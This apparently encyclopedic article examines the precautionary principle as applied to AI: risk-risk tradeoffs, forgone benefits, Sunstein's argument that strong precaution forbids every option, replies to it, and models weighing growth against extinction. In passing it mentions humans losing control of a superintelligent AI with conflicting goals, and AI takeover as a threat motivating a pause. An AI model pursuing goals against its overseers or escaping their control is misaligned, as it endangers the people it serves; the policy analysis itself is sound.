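# Risk-risk tradeoffs and forgone benefits when precaution is applied to AI

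## Precaution, AI and the costs of holding a technology back

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action against a possible harm before scientists are certain that the harm is real. The rules come from environmental law, and since the late 2010s lawyers, economists and technology companies have argued over whether they should also govern artificial intelligence (AI). The main objection is that holding a technology back can be dangerous too, because people miss out on benefits such as earlier diagnoses or fewer car crashes. A gain that a protective measure prevents or postpones is called a forgone benefit. A choice in which reducing one danger raises another is called a risk-risk tradeoff.

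The strength of the objection depends on the precautionary rule. "Precaution" can mean that one police department does without one piece of software or that every leading laboratory stops building stronger models, and the benefits forgone in each case are very different.

### Weak and strong precaution

The idea took hold in German environmental policy in the mid-1970s under the name *Vorsorgeprinzip*. By 2003, versions of it had appeared in at least fourteen international documents, as the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein noted in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. The versions differ a good deal, as three of them show.

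The UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982) says in paragraph 11 that states should avoid activities likely to do irreversible damage to nature. An activity that poses a significant risk must first be examined exhaustively, and its proponents must show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. But if the potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activity "should not proceed", however large its benefits might be.

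Ten years later, the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) used softer wording. Its Principle 15 covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage, and says governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against them. The principle rules out this one reason for delay, but it forbids no activity and assigns no burden of proof. The words "cost-effective" also leave room to consider what a measure would cost, including lost benefits.

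The wording became stricter again in January 1998, when 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened the meeting and published the participants' statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement calls for precautionary measures when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the measures need not be cost-effective. The activity's proponent, instead of the public, bears the burden of proof. The participants wanted this approach applied to "all human endeavors", a phrase broad enough to include software.

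Weak precaution, as in the Rio Declaration, holds that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Strong precaution bars an activity that may cause serious harm until its proponent shows that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement is the usual example of the strong form, though the 1982 World Charter for Nature comes close. Critics mostly object to the strong form. Sunstein, for instance, argues that it forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk.

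The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* describes a thought experiment in which a regulator with modern scientific knowledge must decide whether to approve the first steam engine. Knowing about global warming, the regulator could well refuse, and humanity would then forgo industrialisation and the escape from general scarcity. The OECD doubts that the decision would have to be all or nothing. The regulator could authorise the engine and review its effects on health and the environment at intervals, or run small pilots first.

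### Dangers that protection creates

*Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995), a book of case studies from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, supplied much of the vocabulary for weighing such cases. The target risk is the danger that regulators set out to reduce, and a countervailing risk is a danger that their measure creates or makes worse.

Car airbags are a good example of a risk-risk tradeoff. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, cited US government figures from the year before showing that passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. He also listed lost benefits. If a government bans asbestos to prevent cancers, carmakers may lose the ideal lining for brake pads, and more people may die on the roads. Here the forgone benefit is also a countervailing risk, because the ban indirectly endangers people by removing something that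 kept them safe.

Wiener did not vouch for every item on his list, and he thought some claims of this sort were "no doubt exaggerated". He thought three decades of risk regulation had almost certainly done more good than harm, and he was not arguing for less of it. As one remedy for the airbag problem, he described a smarter airbag that would protect more adults and more children.

Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks into four categories, based on whether the new danger is of the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people.

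| The new danger | Graham and Wiener's name | A hypothetical AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Same type, same people | Risk offset | A regulator withdraws an AI mammogram reader because it misses some cancers. Overworked radiologists then miss other cancers in the same group of women. |
| Different type, same people | Risk substitution | A privacy rule keeps patients' records out of an AI alarm for sepsis. The patients face less danger of a data leak and more danger of late treatment. |
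| Same type, different people | Risk transfer | A city bars driverless taxis after a crash. The operator moves its fleet to another city, where other pedestrians now face the danger. |
| Different type, different people | Risk transformation | A ban on police face recognition spares some people a wrongful arrest. An offender whom the software would have identified goes on to rob someone else. |

A slowdown of the most capable AI models is hard to place in this grid. Its target risk is a catastrophe that could affect everyone, including the people who would wait longer for a new drug. A sick person alive today would trade a lower risk of catastrophe for a higher risk from their illness, while someone born in 2060 would get the protection and may hardly notice the delay.

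Who bears the new danger also affects whether anyone in government looks for it. In *What's the Risk in Risk?*, his 1996 review of the book, Daniel Esty thought its most powerful explanation of regulatory mistakes was that regulators often ignore countervailing risks. These risks are easiest to ignore when the harm is spread thinly over many people or falls outside the agency's mandate.

The legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz argued in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002) that risk tradeoff analysis counts the harmful side effects of regulation and leaves out the beneficial ones. Limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, for example, were meant to clean the air, which they did, but they also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Similarly, a pause meant to keep AI under human control might give software companies time to fix security holes. An analyst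 who counted only the harm to patients kept waiting would miss that benefit.

Scholars also disagree about which harms count as countervailing risks. When a rule makes people poorer, their health may suffer, and some economists count that harm against the rule. Graham and Wiener hesitated to do so because any government spending might have the same effect. Rascoff and Revesz saw no principled way to distinguish these health losses from other side effects, though they had serious doubts about the methods for estimating the losses. The dispute matters a great deal for AI because so much of the promised benefit is economic growth.

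### What each kind of AI precaution gives up

A ban on one use of a technology does not restrict the technology itself. In 2019, for example, San Francisco stopped its police from using face recognition. The city gives up whatever the software would have contributed to solving crimes, but its hospitals and bus companies can still use AI.

A pre-release approval rule requires a developer to satisfy a regulator before selling a product, as makers of many medical devices already must. Patients go without a good product during the review, and they never get products whose makers could not afford the review or did not seek approval. In exchange, the regulator can stop products that would have hurt people. It can still err, either by restricting a safe product (a false alarm) or by allowing a harmful one (a missed danger).

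To set a sensible threshold, a regulator needs some idea of how much would be lost by wrongly allowing a product and by wrongly restricting it. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that regulators and firms can learn this through sandboxes, which are supervised trials of a new product under relaxed rules. He thinks sandboxes are poorly suited to foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, because these models have so many uses that nobody can credibly estimate the losses.

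A slowdown of frontier models, the most capable AI models, restricts work on systems stronger than today's best. It can be a pause, which halts that work for a time, or pacing, which slows it without halting it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as choosing the speed of development, faster when security and resilience are in good order and slower when institutions risk being overwhelmed. He adds that nobody has yet settled what this would mean in practice.

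A slowdown in AI development would mostly delay or prevent future benefits, namely discoveries and services that only stronger models could provide. A pause on frontier models need not stop existing software from screening mammograms for cancer, though it might delay a better successor built on a stronger model. A carelessly drafted law could restrict the existing software too.

### The cost of delay, and two camps that want caution

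The phrase "harm of inaction" confuses this debate because it doesn't specify who is failing to act. The harm may be a wrongful arrest or a biased hiring decision if a government fails to regulate, or a missed tumour if a hospital fails to adopt a useful tool. Both senses of inaction appear in the declarations. The Rio text is directed against governments that postpone protective measures, while the Wingspread participants asked decision-makers to examine all the alternatives, "including no action", by which they meant leaving the risky activity undone.

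"Cost of delay" is a clearer name for everything people lose when governments or companies hold AI back. Estimating it requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the delay. If no hospital would have bought a tool anyway, patients lose nothing when a regulator delays it by a year.

Two camps call for precaution, and they worry about different harms. The present-harms camp is made up of researchers and advocates who prioritize the harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Their demands tend to concern particular uses and products, so the benefits that could be lost are mostly those of systems that exist now or could soon be on sale.

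The catastrophe camp is most concerned that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. It focuses on the most capable models, and its members disagree about how much to slow AI development. Eli Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible. That year Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed pacing AI but rejected a pause, partly because "there are great benefits to AI" (quoted in Lifland 2026).

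### Who presses the objection

Much of the case against precaution in AI comes from people with a professional or financial interest in the technology. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin wrote *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies. They claim that precautionary policies make AI slower and more expensive to develop, lower its quality and discourage its adoption. As a result, they argue, consumers have fewer options and pay higher prices, the economy grows more slowly, and countries competing with China lose ground in national security.

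They recommend replacing precaution with an "innovation principle", which holds that most innovations benefit society and pose only modest risks, so governments should clear the way for them and add guardrails where necessary. The European Risk Forum proposed a principle of that name to the European Union's leaders in 2013, and according to the OECD it has no basis in law.

ITIF also sorted precautionary policies by whether they treat AI as too dangerous to allow, too dangerous unless proven safe, or too dangerous without strict regulation. None of these categories is specifically for slowing the development of the most capable models, an idea that drew wide attention only in 2023. Castro (2023) warned again, in *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation*, that many proposed laws would harm innovation.

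Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) says the crucial issue is whether the law starts from precaution or from a "proactionary" principle, with many hybrids between the two.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, makes the bluntest case against holding AI back. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, he named the precautionary principle as an enemy and wrote that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives". He described deaths that an AI system could have prevented, had it existed, as a form of murder.

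Some scholars distrust claims about the costs of precaution. In a white paper discussed in Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir argue that some policymakers in the United States and Britain equate precaution with luddism to advance a neoliberal and libertarian agenda. Such a motive, or a commercial one, is a reason to check the claims closely, but it does not show that the losses are imaginary.

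The argument resumed in September 2026, when several chief executives of AI companies began calling for a slowdown, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Executives elsewhere objected, including Ravi Kumar S, who runs the IT services company Cognizant and opposed the idea in *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (TIME, 28 September). His company has invested heavily in AI for business, according to Cognizant's *Ravi Kumar S Recognized on TIME100 AI List* (2026). Its clients want help building AI into their operations, and Kumar expected this to open a bigger market than the firm had ever reached, as Edgecliffe-Johnson (2025) reported in *Cognizant's CEO on staying ahead of the tech jobs 'tsunami'*.

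*Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives* (Newton, 2026), published in the trade magazine Medical Economics on 18 November, makes the medical case against slowing AI. Mika Newton runs a company that assembles patients' medical histories from the places that have treated them. Newton begins with an estimate that diagnostic error kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans a year, and calls this "the baseline a slowdown would protect". The article also cites lower sepsis mortality where clinicians quickly confirmed an AI system's warnings, and a Swedish trial in which AI-supported screening found more breast cancers. Newton writes that people who want a slowdown have only a scenario to set against these results.

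Newton's last complaint is about the scope of a slowdown. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,500 AI-enabled medical devices, and Newton says most of them do dull but vital work such as spotting strokes on scans. If advocates of a slowdown mean to cover only frontier models, Newton wants them to say so plainly and to write the exemption for medicine themselves.

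## The argument that precaution forbids every option, and its critics

Newton's complaint about patients kept waiting has an older and more general form. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) argued that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option and so gives no guidance, whereas most critics say that the principle costs too much. He expanded this short magazine piece into a long law review article the next year.

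### Sunstein's argument step by step

1. Strong precaution bars any step that may cause serious harm, unless someone has shown that the step is safe.
2. Regulating a technology may cause serious harm.
3. Leaving the technology unregulated may cause serious harm.
4. Every measure in between may cause serious harm too.
5. Strong precaution therefore bars regulation, non-regulation and everything in between.

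Both sides accept step 3, since people who call for precaution think an unregulated technology may hurt someone. The argument depends mainly on step 2, the claim that regulating may itself cause serious harm, which Sunstein defends with a series of cases.

Some rules take away a benefit. Requiring long testing of new drugs protects people from bad drugs, but it also keeps good ones from patients who need them. Other rules push people towards something worse. Sunstein reports that in 2001 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency said the cost of removing arsenic had forced some water companies to close, and that their customers had dug wells with even worse water.

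Expensive rules may also kill people by making them poorer. Researchers have variously estimated that regulation causes one death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million spent. Sunstein endorses none of these figures, and the link is in dispute, but he thinks it plausible enough to trouble anyone who takes worst cases seriously. The arsenic limit he discusses would have cost over $200 million a year, and it might have saved as few as five lives a year or more than a hundred. The limit would therefore kill nearly six people for each one it saved on the most pessimistic figures, and four people while saving over a hundred on the most optimistic.

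A defender of precaution can dispute step 1 of the argument. The Wingspread Statement puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an "activity", and a ban is arguably not an activity. On this reading, a regulator who withholds a drug has not poisoned anyone. This avoids the paralysis, but a principle meant to protect health would then count the patients whom a drug kills and ignore those who die for lack of it. The reading is also hard to apply to the arsenic case, where the rule leads people to drink dirtier water.

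The word "may" also matters. Sunstein reads strong precaution as applying whenever a harm has a minimal level of scientific plausibility. Almost any technology meets that threshold, and so does almost any regulation. Several replies to Sunstein depend on the possibility that a higher threshold would apply to one but not the other.

### A diagnostic tool with a hidden fault

In an invented case, a company has built an AI tool that reads medical scans. Over one year the tool would prevent 200 deaths, but there is a 5 percent chance that it has a hidden fault, which would kill 1,000 people in that year. To keep the sums simple, suppose it prevents the 200 deaths with or without the fault.

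Strong precaution bars release, because release may kill 1,000 people. It also bars waiting for a year, because 200 people whom the tool could have saved would die. It bars a compromise too. Suppose the regulator lets a tenth of hospitals use the tool for three months, long enough to reveal any fault, and then releases it everywhere or withdraws it. If the tool is sound, 45 people die during the trial because their hospitals did not have it. If the tool is faulty, it also kills 25 people in the trial hospitals, and another 150 die without it over the following nine months.

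| Option | Deaths if the tool is sound (95%) | Deaths if it has the fault (5%) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everywhere | 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Wait a year | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Three-month trial | 45 | 220 | about 54 |

The last column weights the deaths in each case by their probability. By this measure, release is far better than waiting and slightly better than the trial. The trial becomes the best option when the chance of a fault reaches about 5.5 percent. Waiting becomes better than release only above 20 percent, since a fifth of 1,000 is 200. A regulator who weighs deaths this way can rank the options and see how firm the ranking is, whereas strong precaution forbids all three without ranking them.

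Regulators rarely have a single figure for the chance of a fault, but they may not need one. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends breakeven analysis when experts can give only a range. If experts put the chance of a fault between 1 and 40 percent, the regulator can't tell whether release or the trial is better. But the trial is better than a year's wait at every point in that range, so the regulator can rule out waiting.

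### When nobody can undo the mistake

Now suppose that hospitals could not stop using the tool, and that the fault would kill 1,000 people a year for ten years. Suppose also that a year of testing would find any fault and that engineers could then repair it. Waiting would still lead to 200 deaths. Releasing the tool now could lead to 10,000, so a 5 percent chance of the fault means 500 expected deaths. Waiting leads to fewer expected deaths if that chance is above 2 percent, rather than 20 percent as before.

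Waiting has become more attractive because the regulator can still release the tool next year, but she cannot take it back after releasing it. Economists call this advantage quasi-option value, and Kaivanto cites a 1974 paper by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher that applied the idea to building on wilderness. The value depends on what people learn in the meantime. If nobody tests the tool during the year, 200 people die and the regulator knows no more than before. Their deaths are irreversible too, so the possibility that a technology will do permanent harm isn't enough to justify waiting.

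If the fault could end humanity, it would kill about eight billion people. Its expected deaths would equal the 200 deaths from waiting if its chance were one in 40 million, and that threshold would be lower if future generations count. Nobody can measure so small a chance, and someone could imagine a catastrophe with those odds for almost any product. At this extreme, weighing expected deaths becomes nearly as restrictive as strong precaution.

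The worry about extinction is better founded for frontier models than for a scan reader, and the benefits at stake are larger. Suppose, for illustration, that delaying frontier AI by a year would cause ten million deaths. The delay would then be expected to save more lives than it lost if it had more than a one in 800 chance of preventing extinction.

The delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by that amount. A pause that leaves the danger unchanged only postpones it. A pause may also raise the chance of some other disaster, for instance if a pandemic arrives before the AI that could have helped design a vaccine, and this increase has to be subtracted from the reduction in extinction risk.

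### Rewriting the principle

Sunstein criticized one reading of the principle, so an obvious reply is to formulate a better one. In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson found that all versions share the same structure. If an activity might cause a certain kind of harm, and the evidence for this meets a certain standard, then decision-makers should apply a certain remedy. The versions differ in the harm, the standard of evidence and the remedy they specify.

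Manson gave an extreme example, which he called the catastrophe principle. It requires a remedy whenever a catastrophe is possible, however unlikely. But the remedy might also lead to catastrophe. Manson imagined a climate treaty that wrecks economies, causes political unrest and ends in nuclear war. The catastrophe principle doesn't allow anyone to dismiss this chain of events as far-fetched, so it forbids the same remedy it requires. A version with a stricter standard of evidence need not have this problem.

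Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, also thought that careful wording could answer much of the criticism. One charge was that precaution leads people to take greater risks elsewhere. They replied that anyone who applies the principle should apply it to the precautions too. This is sensible, but it concedes Sunstein's point that a regulator's own steps fall under the rule. Paralysis then depends on whether any precaution can pass it.

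Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), complained that replies to the basic objections were still unclear. He proposed an account of proportionality with two requirements. The first, consistency, is that a version of the principle can justify a precaution only if that same version does not also forbid it. The second is that if several precautions meet the first requirement, decision-makers should prefer the least costly.

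In the diagnostic tool example, suppose the rule bars any step that could lead to more than 100 deaths. Release, waiting and the trial all fail, which is the paralysis Sunstein describes. If the limit is 500 instead, release still fails because it could kill 1,000 people, but waiting and the trial both pass. The regulator should then choose the trial because it has fewer expected deaths. That is a reasonable answer, and she needs probabilities only for this last comparison.

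But the answer depends on the limit of 500 deaths, since at 1,500 the rule would bar nothing. The number needs a defence, and the natural one is that it leads to sensible trade-offs between the tool's dangers and its benefits. Sunstein had predicted this. He accepted that people could amend the principle to escape paralysis, but thought that the more they amended it, the more it would resemble an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits.

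Some of its defenders are happy with that. The article *The precautionary principle* treats the principle as advice to list the feasible alternatives when setting out a decision and to include scientifically uncertain outcomes. It does not change the standard rules for choosing among those alternatives. In its 2000 guidelines, the European Commission likewise asked officials to keep precautions proportionate, treat similar risks alike, and examine the costs and benefits of both action and inaction. Sunstein found these guidelines generally sensible, so his argument counts little against the version of the principle that European officials are supposed to follow.

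### Gardiner's core principle

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner stayed closer to the principle's original intent. He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example that Sunstein quotes, option A leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and option B to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, someone who has no idea of the odds should choose B.

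Maximin gives a poor answer for the diagnostic tool. The worst outcome of waiting is 200 deaths, against 220 for the trial and 1,000 for release, so maximin picks waiting, the option with by far the most expected deaths. Gardiner avoids results like this by limiting the rule to cases that meet three conditions, which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes.
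- The people choosing care little for anything they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could turn out in ways that those people could hardly accept.

Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic. The diagnostic tool fails the first condition because the chance of a fault is known, and the second because 200 lives are not a small gain. His principle therefore does not apply, and the regulator can go back to weighing deaths.

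Frontier AI fits the conditions better, though not completely. Sunstein asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and he doubts that anyone has a basis for an answer. Extinction is an outcome that people could hardly accept. The condition about gains is harder to meet. Gardiner thought that climate policy could meet it because the costs of stabilising emissions were large but manageable. Sunstein disagrees about climate and makes the same objection for AI, arguing that eliminating its worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth.

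How much people care about those gains depends on who they are and how long the delay lasts. A healthy thirty-year-old may not much mind whether a cancer drug arrives in 2035 or 2037, but someone with that cancer would mind very much. So the condition is easier to meet for a short pause than for a long one, though no pause meets it for everybody.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the search for a central principle. It sketches several precautionary practices from navigation and argues that together they match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's rule does. It also denies that anyone can rank such practices from weak to strong. If that is right, a regulator should ask which practice suits a particular AI system rather than how precautionary the practice is.

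None of these replies answers the objection to strong precaution if releasing an AI system and delaying it might both be catastrophic. Gardiner's principle requires a cautious option with a tolerable worst case, and here there isn't one. Steel's consistency test rejects both options if both catastrophes fall within the rule's limits. Manson's approach allows a stricter standard of evidence, but this helps only if the evidence for one catastrophe is better than the evidence for the other.

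Steel's test does support measures that could not realistically cause a disaster themselves, such as safety tests before release or a duty to report accidents. It could also support a long pause if the evidence that stronger models might cause a catastrophe were clearly better than the evidence that the pause might cause one. Both advocates and opponents of a pause would have to make that comparison.

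### Miracles

Sunstein was more sympathetic to precaution when he returned to worst-case scenarios in 2024. He wrote about Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which people can list the possible outcomes of a choice but cannot say how likely each one is. In an example he borrowed from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist could be made to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on that estimate.

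Many economists say that maximin makes sense only for someone with an infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein rejects this objection because it assumes that people have probabilities to work with. He worries more that a regulator who eliminates the worst case may also eliminate the best, which he calls a potential "miracle". Suppose a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, and nobody knows the odds. A regulator following maximin would ban it. Sunstein would be inclined to allow it if society could easily bear the loss.

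He also points out that maximin could use up a whole budget. A society might face a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many other hazards that are very bad and very likely. If it paid to prevent the catastrophes first, it might have nothing left for the other hazards.

The argument from miracles is stronger against a permanent ban on frontier AI than against a pause. A ban would lose every cure that stronger models might have found. A two-year pause would presumably delay most of those cures by two years, although people who died in the meantime would never benefit. Extinction would rule out miracles permanently, so anyone who cares about the best cases also has a reason to care about survival.

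Despite the possibility of miracles, Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the chance of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He names AI as a possible example. If people then take too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". This position differs noticeably from the paralysis argument, though even in 2003 he wanted unlikely catastrophes to receive careful attention.

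### Trial, error and wealth

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, thought that demanding proof of safety would make people less safe. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he argued that societies discover most dangers by trying things and correcting what goes wrong. If people must guarantee that a trial will produce no errors before they run it, they stop learning. He also thought that wealth protects people from dangers nobody foresaw, because a rich country has hospitals, engineers and spare money to deal with them.

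The three-month trial of the diagnostic tool is the sort of thing Wildavsky had in mind. If the tool has the fault, it kills 25 people in the trial hospitals, and the regulator learns enough to avoid a much larger disaster. Wildavsky's claim about wealth is less secure. Richer countries and people do tend to be healthier, but a regulator can't work out from this how many deaths a particular rule would cause by making people poorer. Sunstein cites two economists, Paul Portney and Robert Stavins, who thought such deaths possible but unlikely.

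The obvious objection is that trial and error works only if people survive their errors. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that if people lost control of a superintelligent AI system whose goals conflicted with theirs, they could not correct the mistake, so humanity "may have only one shot at getting this right".

Wildavsky favoured acting in advance against dangers that people could predict well and knew how to address. Otherwise he recommended resilience, the capacity to recover from whatever happens. An AI takeover is hard to predict and nobody is sure how to prevent one, so his scheme seems to call for resilience, which is useless against extinction. Trial and error may still help earlier, because developers can learn from the failures of weaker models if stronger models fail in similar ways. But they cannot be sure of that until they have built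 a stronger model.

### How strong the evidence should be

Kaivanto avoids the paralysis by giving up strong precaution and treating weak precaution as a choice between two harmful mistakes, false alarms and missed dangers. Kaivanto balances them with signal detection theory, a set of statistical methods for deciding whether a noisy measurement shows something real.

Return to the diagnostic tool, and suppose that early tests produce a worrying result. How worrying must it be before the regulator should choose a year's ban over release? Kaivanto's condition for the best threshold, put into words, is:

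**Required strength of evidence = (chance that the tool is sound ÷ chance that it is faulty) × (extra cost of a false alarm ÷ extra cost of a missed danger)**

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the test result is with a faulty tool than with a sound one. A false alarm causes 200 extra deaths, because the regulator bans a sound tool. A missed danger causes 800 extra deaths, because the faulty tool kills 1,000 people if she allows it, while 200 die if she bans it. The required strength is therefore (0.95 ÷ 0.05) × (200 ÷ 800), or 4.75. Evidence of this strength would raise the chance of a fault from 5 to 20 percent, the same threshold as before.

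When one mistake would be far worse than the other, almost no test result could change the decision, so the regulator has no reason to wait for one. She should give the product a red light if missing a danger would be the far worse mistake, or a green light if a false alarm would be. When the two mistakes are closer in severity, Kaivanto recommends an amber light, which means to wait and monitor.

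The range for amber shrinks as the science gets worse. If the tests could not distinguish a faulty tool from a sound one at all, even a small difference in expected costs would lead the regulator to choose red or green. Kaivanto thinks this could help explain why arguments over AI become so polarised. People who distrust the research see no point in waiting for more of it, so they choose whichever answer fits their own view of the costs.

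If the ban itself creates danger, the regulator needs stronger evidence to justify it, because a false alarm does more harm and a correct ban does less good. If the ban were as deadly as the fault, missing the fault would do no more harm than the ban, and no evidence could justify the ban. The method can therefore handle cases where both release and delay might be catastrophic, provided that someone can estimate how bad each catastrophe would be.

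That is a large proviso, and Kaivanto expects interest groups to dispute every number in the formula. The method also fails if a cost is infinite, and some people implicitly assign an infinite cost to extinction when they refuse to trade any risk of it for any benefit. It has the same problem with foundation models as sandboxes do, because nobody can credibly estimate the costs. The formula works best for systems that people disagree about least, such as a scan reader.

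### Two cases for acting early on AI

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that people often misjudge the harm of acting too late. They describe AI as part of a complex system, whose many interacting parts behave together in ways that are hard to predict from the parts themselves. In such a system a small failure can spread, as when a power cut takes down the internet, which then causes more power cuts. By the time regulators fully understand such a failure, it may be too late to stop it.

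Their main claim is that the damage from a spreading danger often multiplies when regulators delay, while the burdens of intervening early often only add up. A government that closes its borders at the start of an epidemic may stop it, while the same measure a month later may achieve little. Their AI example is a regulator who requires extra safeguards after interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, instead of waiting for the final report.

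The argument is persuasive for a measure that modest. Extra safeguards take a company some money and time, while a fault in an AI system that helps run a power grid could spread quickly. The argument is less persuasive for a long pause on frontier models, because the losses can multiply too. Scientific discoveries lead to other discoveries, and economic growth compounds. Kolt and colleagues say only that the costs of early action are "often" additive, and their case for precaution depends on how closely an AI system is connected to others. Regulators would have little reason to hurry over an AI system that reads scans on one hospital's computers.

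Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how large the risk is. They base this duty on the human right to life and on the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. They compare the situation with the climate negotiations of the early 1990s, when Vanuatu's ambassador said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" to explain why small island states could not wait for conclusive proof.

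Several court rulings support their case. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must take precautions against seabed mining damage if there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The European Court of Human Rights drew on the principle in 2009 when it ruled against Romania for failing to properly assess certain industrial risks. But these cases concerned pollution and other physical hazards, and the principle's legal standing is unsettled even for such hazards. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general rule.

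Druzin and colleagues would also make AI developers prove that their products are safe before selling them, partly because the developers know most about the dangers. They concede that this reading of the principle does not yet have enough international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to shift the burden of proof in a dispute over pulp mills on the Uruguay River.

One critic they quote, the legal scholar John McGinnis, opposes regulating AI for existential risk on the grounds that AI's benefits are certain and substantial, while there is no consensus that the risk exists. The lack of consensus is a weak reason for doing nothing, since even the mild Rio Declaration rejects scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Some of the benefits are also uncertain. For example, hospitals can measure how today's software helps their patients, but nobody knows which cures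 a stronger model would lead to.

A legal duty to act would still leave governments to decide what to do. Under the Rio text, measures should be "cost-effective", and a state could plausibly meet such a duty with mandatory safety tests instead of a pause. Patients who might die during a long pause also have a right to life. If a government must protect them as well, it has to compare the danger from AI with the danger from a pause, as Sunstein wanted regulators to do.

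## Mathematical models of how long to delay advanced AI

A government needs a common unit to compare the danger from AI with the danger from a pause. Since 2023, a few economists and a philosopher have built models that measure both in dollars, years of life or services to customers. The models deal with slowing or stopping the most capable AI. They hardly apply to a ban on one use, or to approval rules for a product such as a scan reader.

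Each modeller works out what people should do if certain assumptions hold, and none claims to know how dangerous advanced AI is. Changing one assumption can change the recommendation from launching immediately to waiting several decades.

### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagined an AI that makes the economy grow much faster but might kill everyone. People can run it for as long as they like and then switch it off, keeping the wealth it has created. Jones asks when they should stop. His answer depends on three quantities:

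- *g* is the growth in consumption per person from one more year of running the AI. Jones sets it at 10 percent, about five times the normal American rate.
- *δ* (delta) is the chance that one more year of running the AI kills everyone.
- *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and economists put the value of a year of life at around $250,000, so *v* is about 6.

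Suppose people are deciding whether to run the AI for another year. For someone who consumes $40,000, growth of 10 percent is worth $4,000 in every later year of life. If δ is 1 percent, that person also has a 1 percent chance of losing those later years, each worth $250,000. This is an expected loss of $2,500 for each year, which is less than the gain, so the AI should keep running. The number of later years makes no difference because it multiplies the gain and the loss equally, and the same is true of the number of people. Dividing both amounts by consumption gives Jones's rule:

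**Keep running the AI as long as δ × v is no more than g.**

If δ is 2 percent, the expected loss is $5,000 against a gain of $4,000, and nobody should switch the AI on.

At 1 percent, people should run the AI until *v* reaches 10 and then stop. The value of a year of life rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for an extra dollar. How fast it rises depends on their relative risk aversion. When this is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, without limit. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and well-being approaches a ceiling.

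With log utility, *v* equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, with today's consumption set to 1. It reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years at 10 percent yearly growth. The chance of surviving 40 years at a 1 percent yearly risk is about two thirds. With risk aversion of 2, *v* equals 7 times consumption, minus 1, so it reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 percent.

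| Relative risk aversion | If the yearly risk is 1 percent | If the yearly risk is 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | Run the AI for 40 years, with a 33 percent chance of extinction | Never start |
| 2 | Run it for 4.5 years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction | Never start |
| 3 | Run it for 2.4 years, with a 2 percent chance of extinction | Never start |

Jones calls the two yearly risks "completely made up", so a government can't use the table to decide whether to run the AI. But the table does show that confident answers deserve little trust. Experts cannot say whether the yearly risk is 1 or 2 percent, and with log utility the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years if it is 1 percent and never to run it if it is 2 percent.

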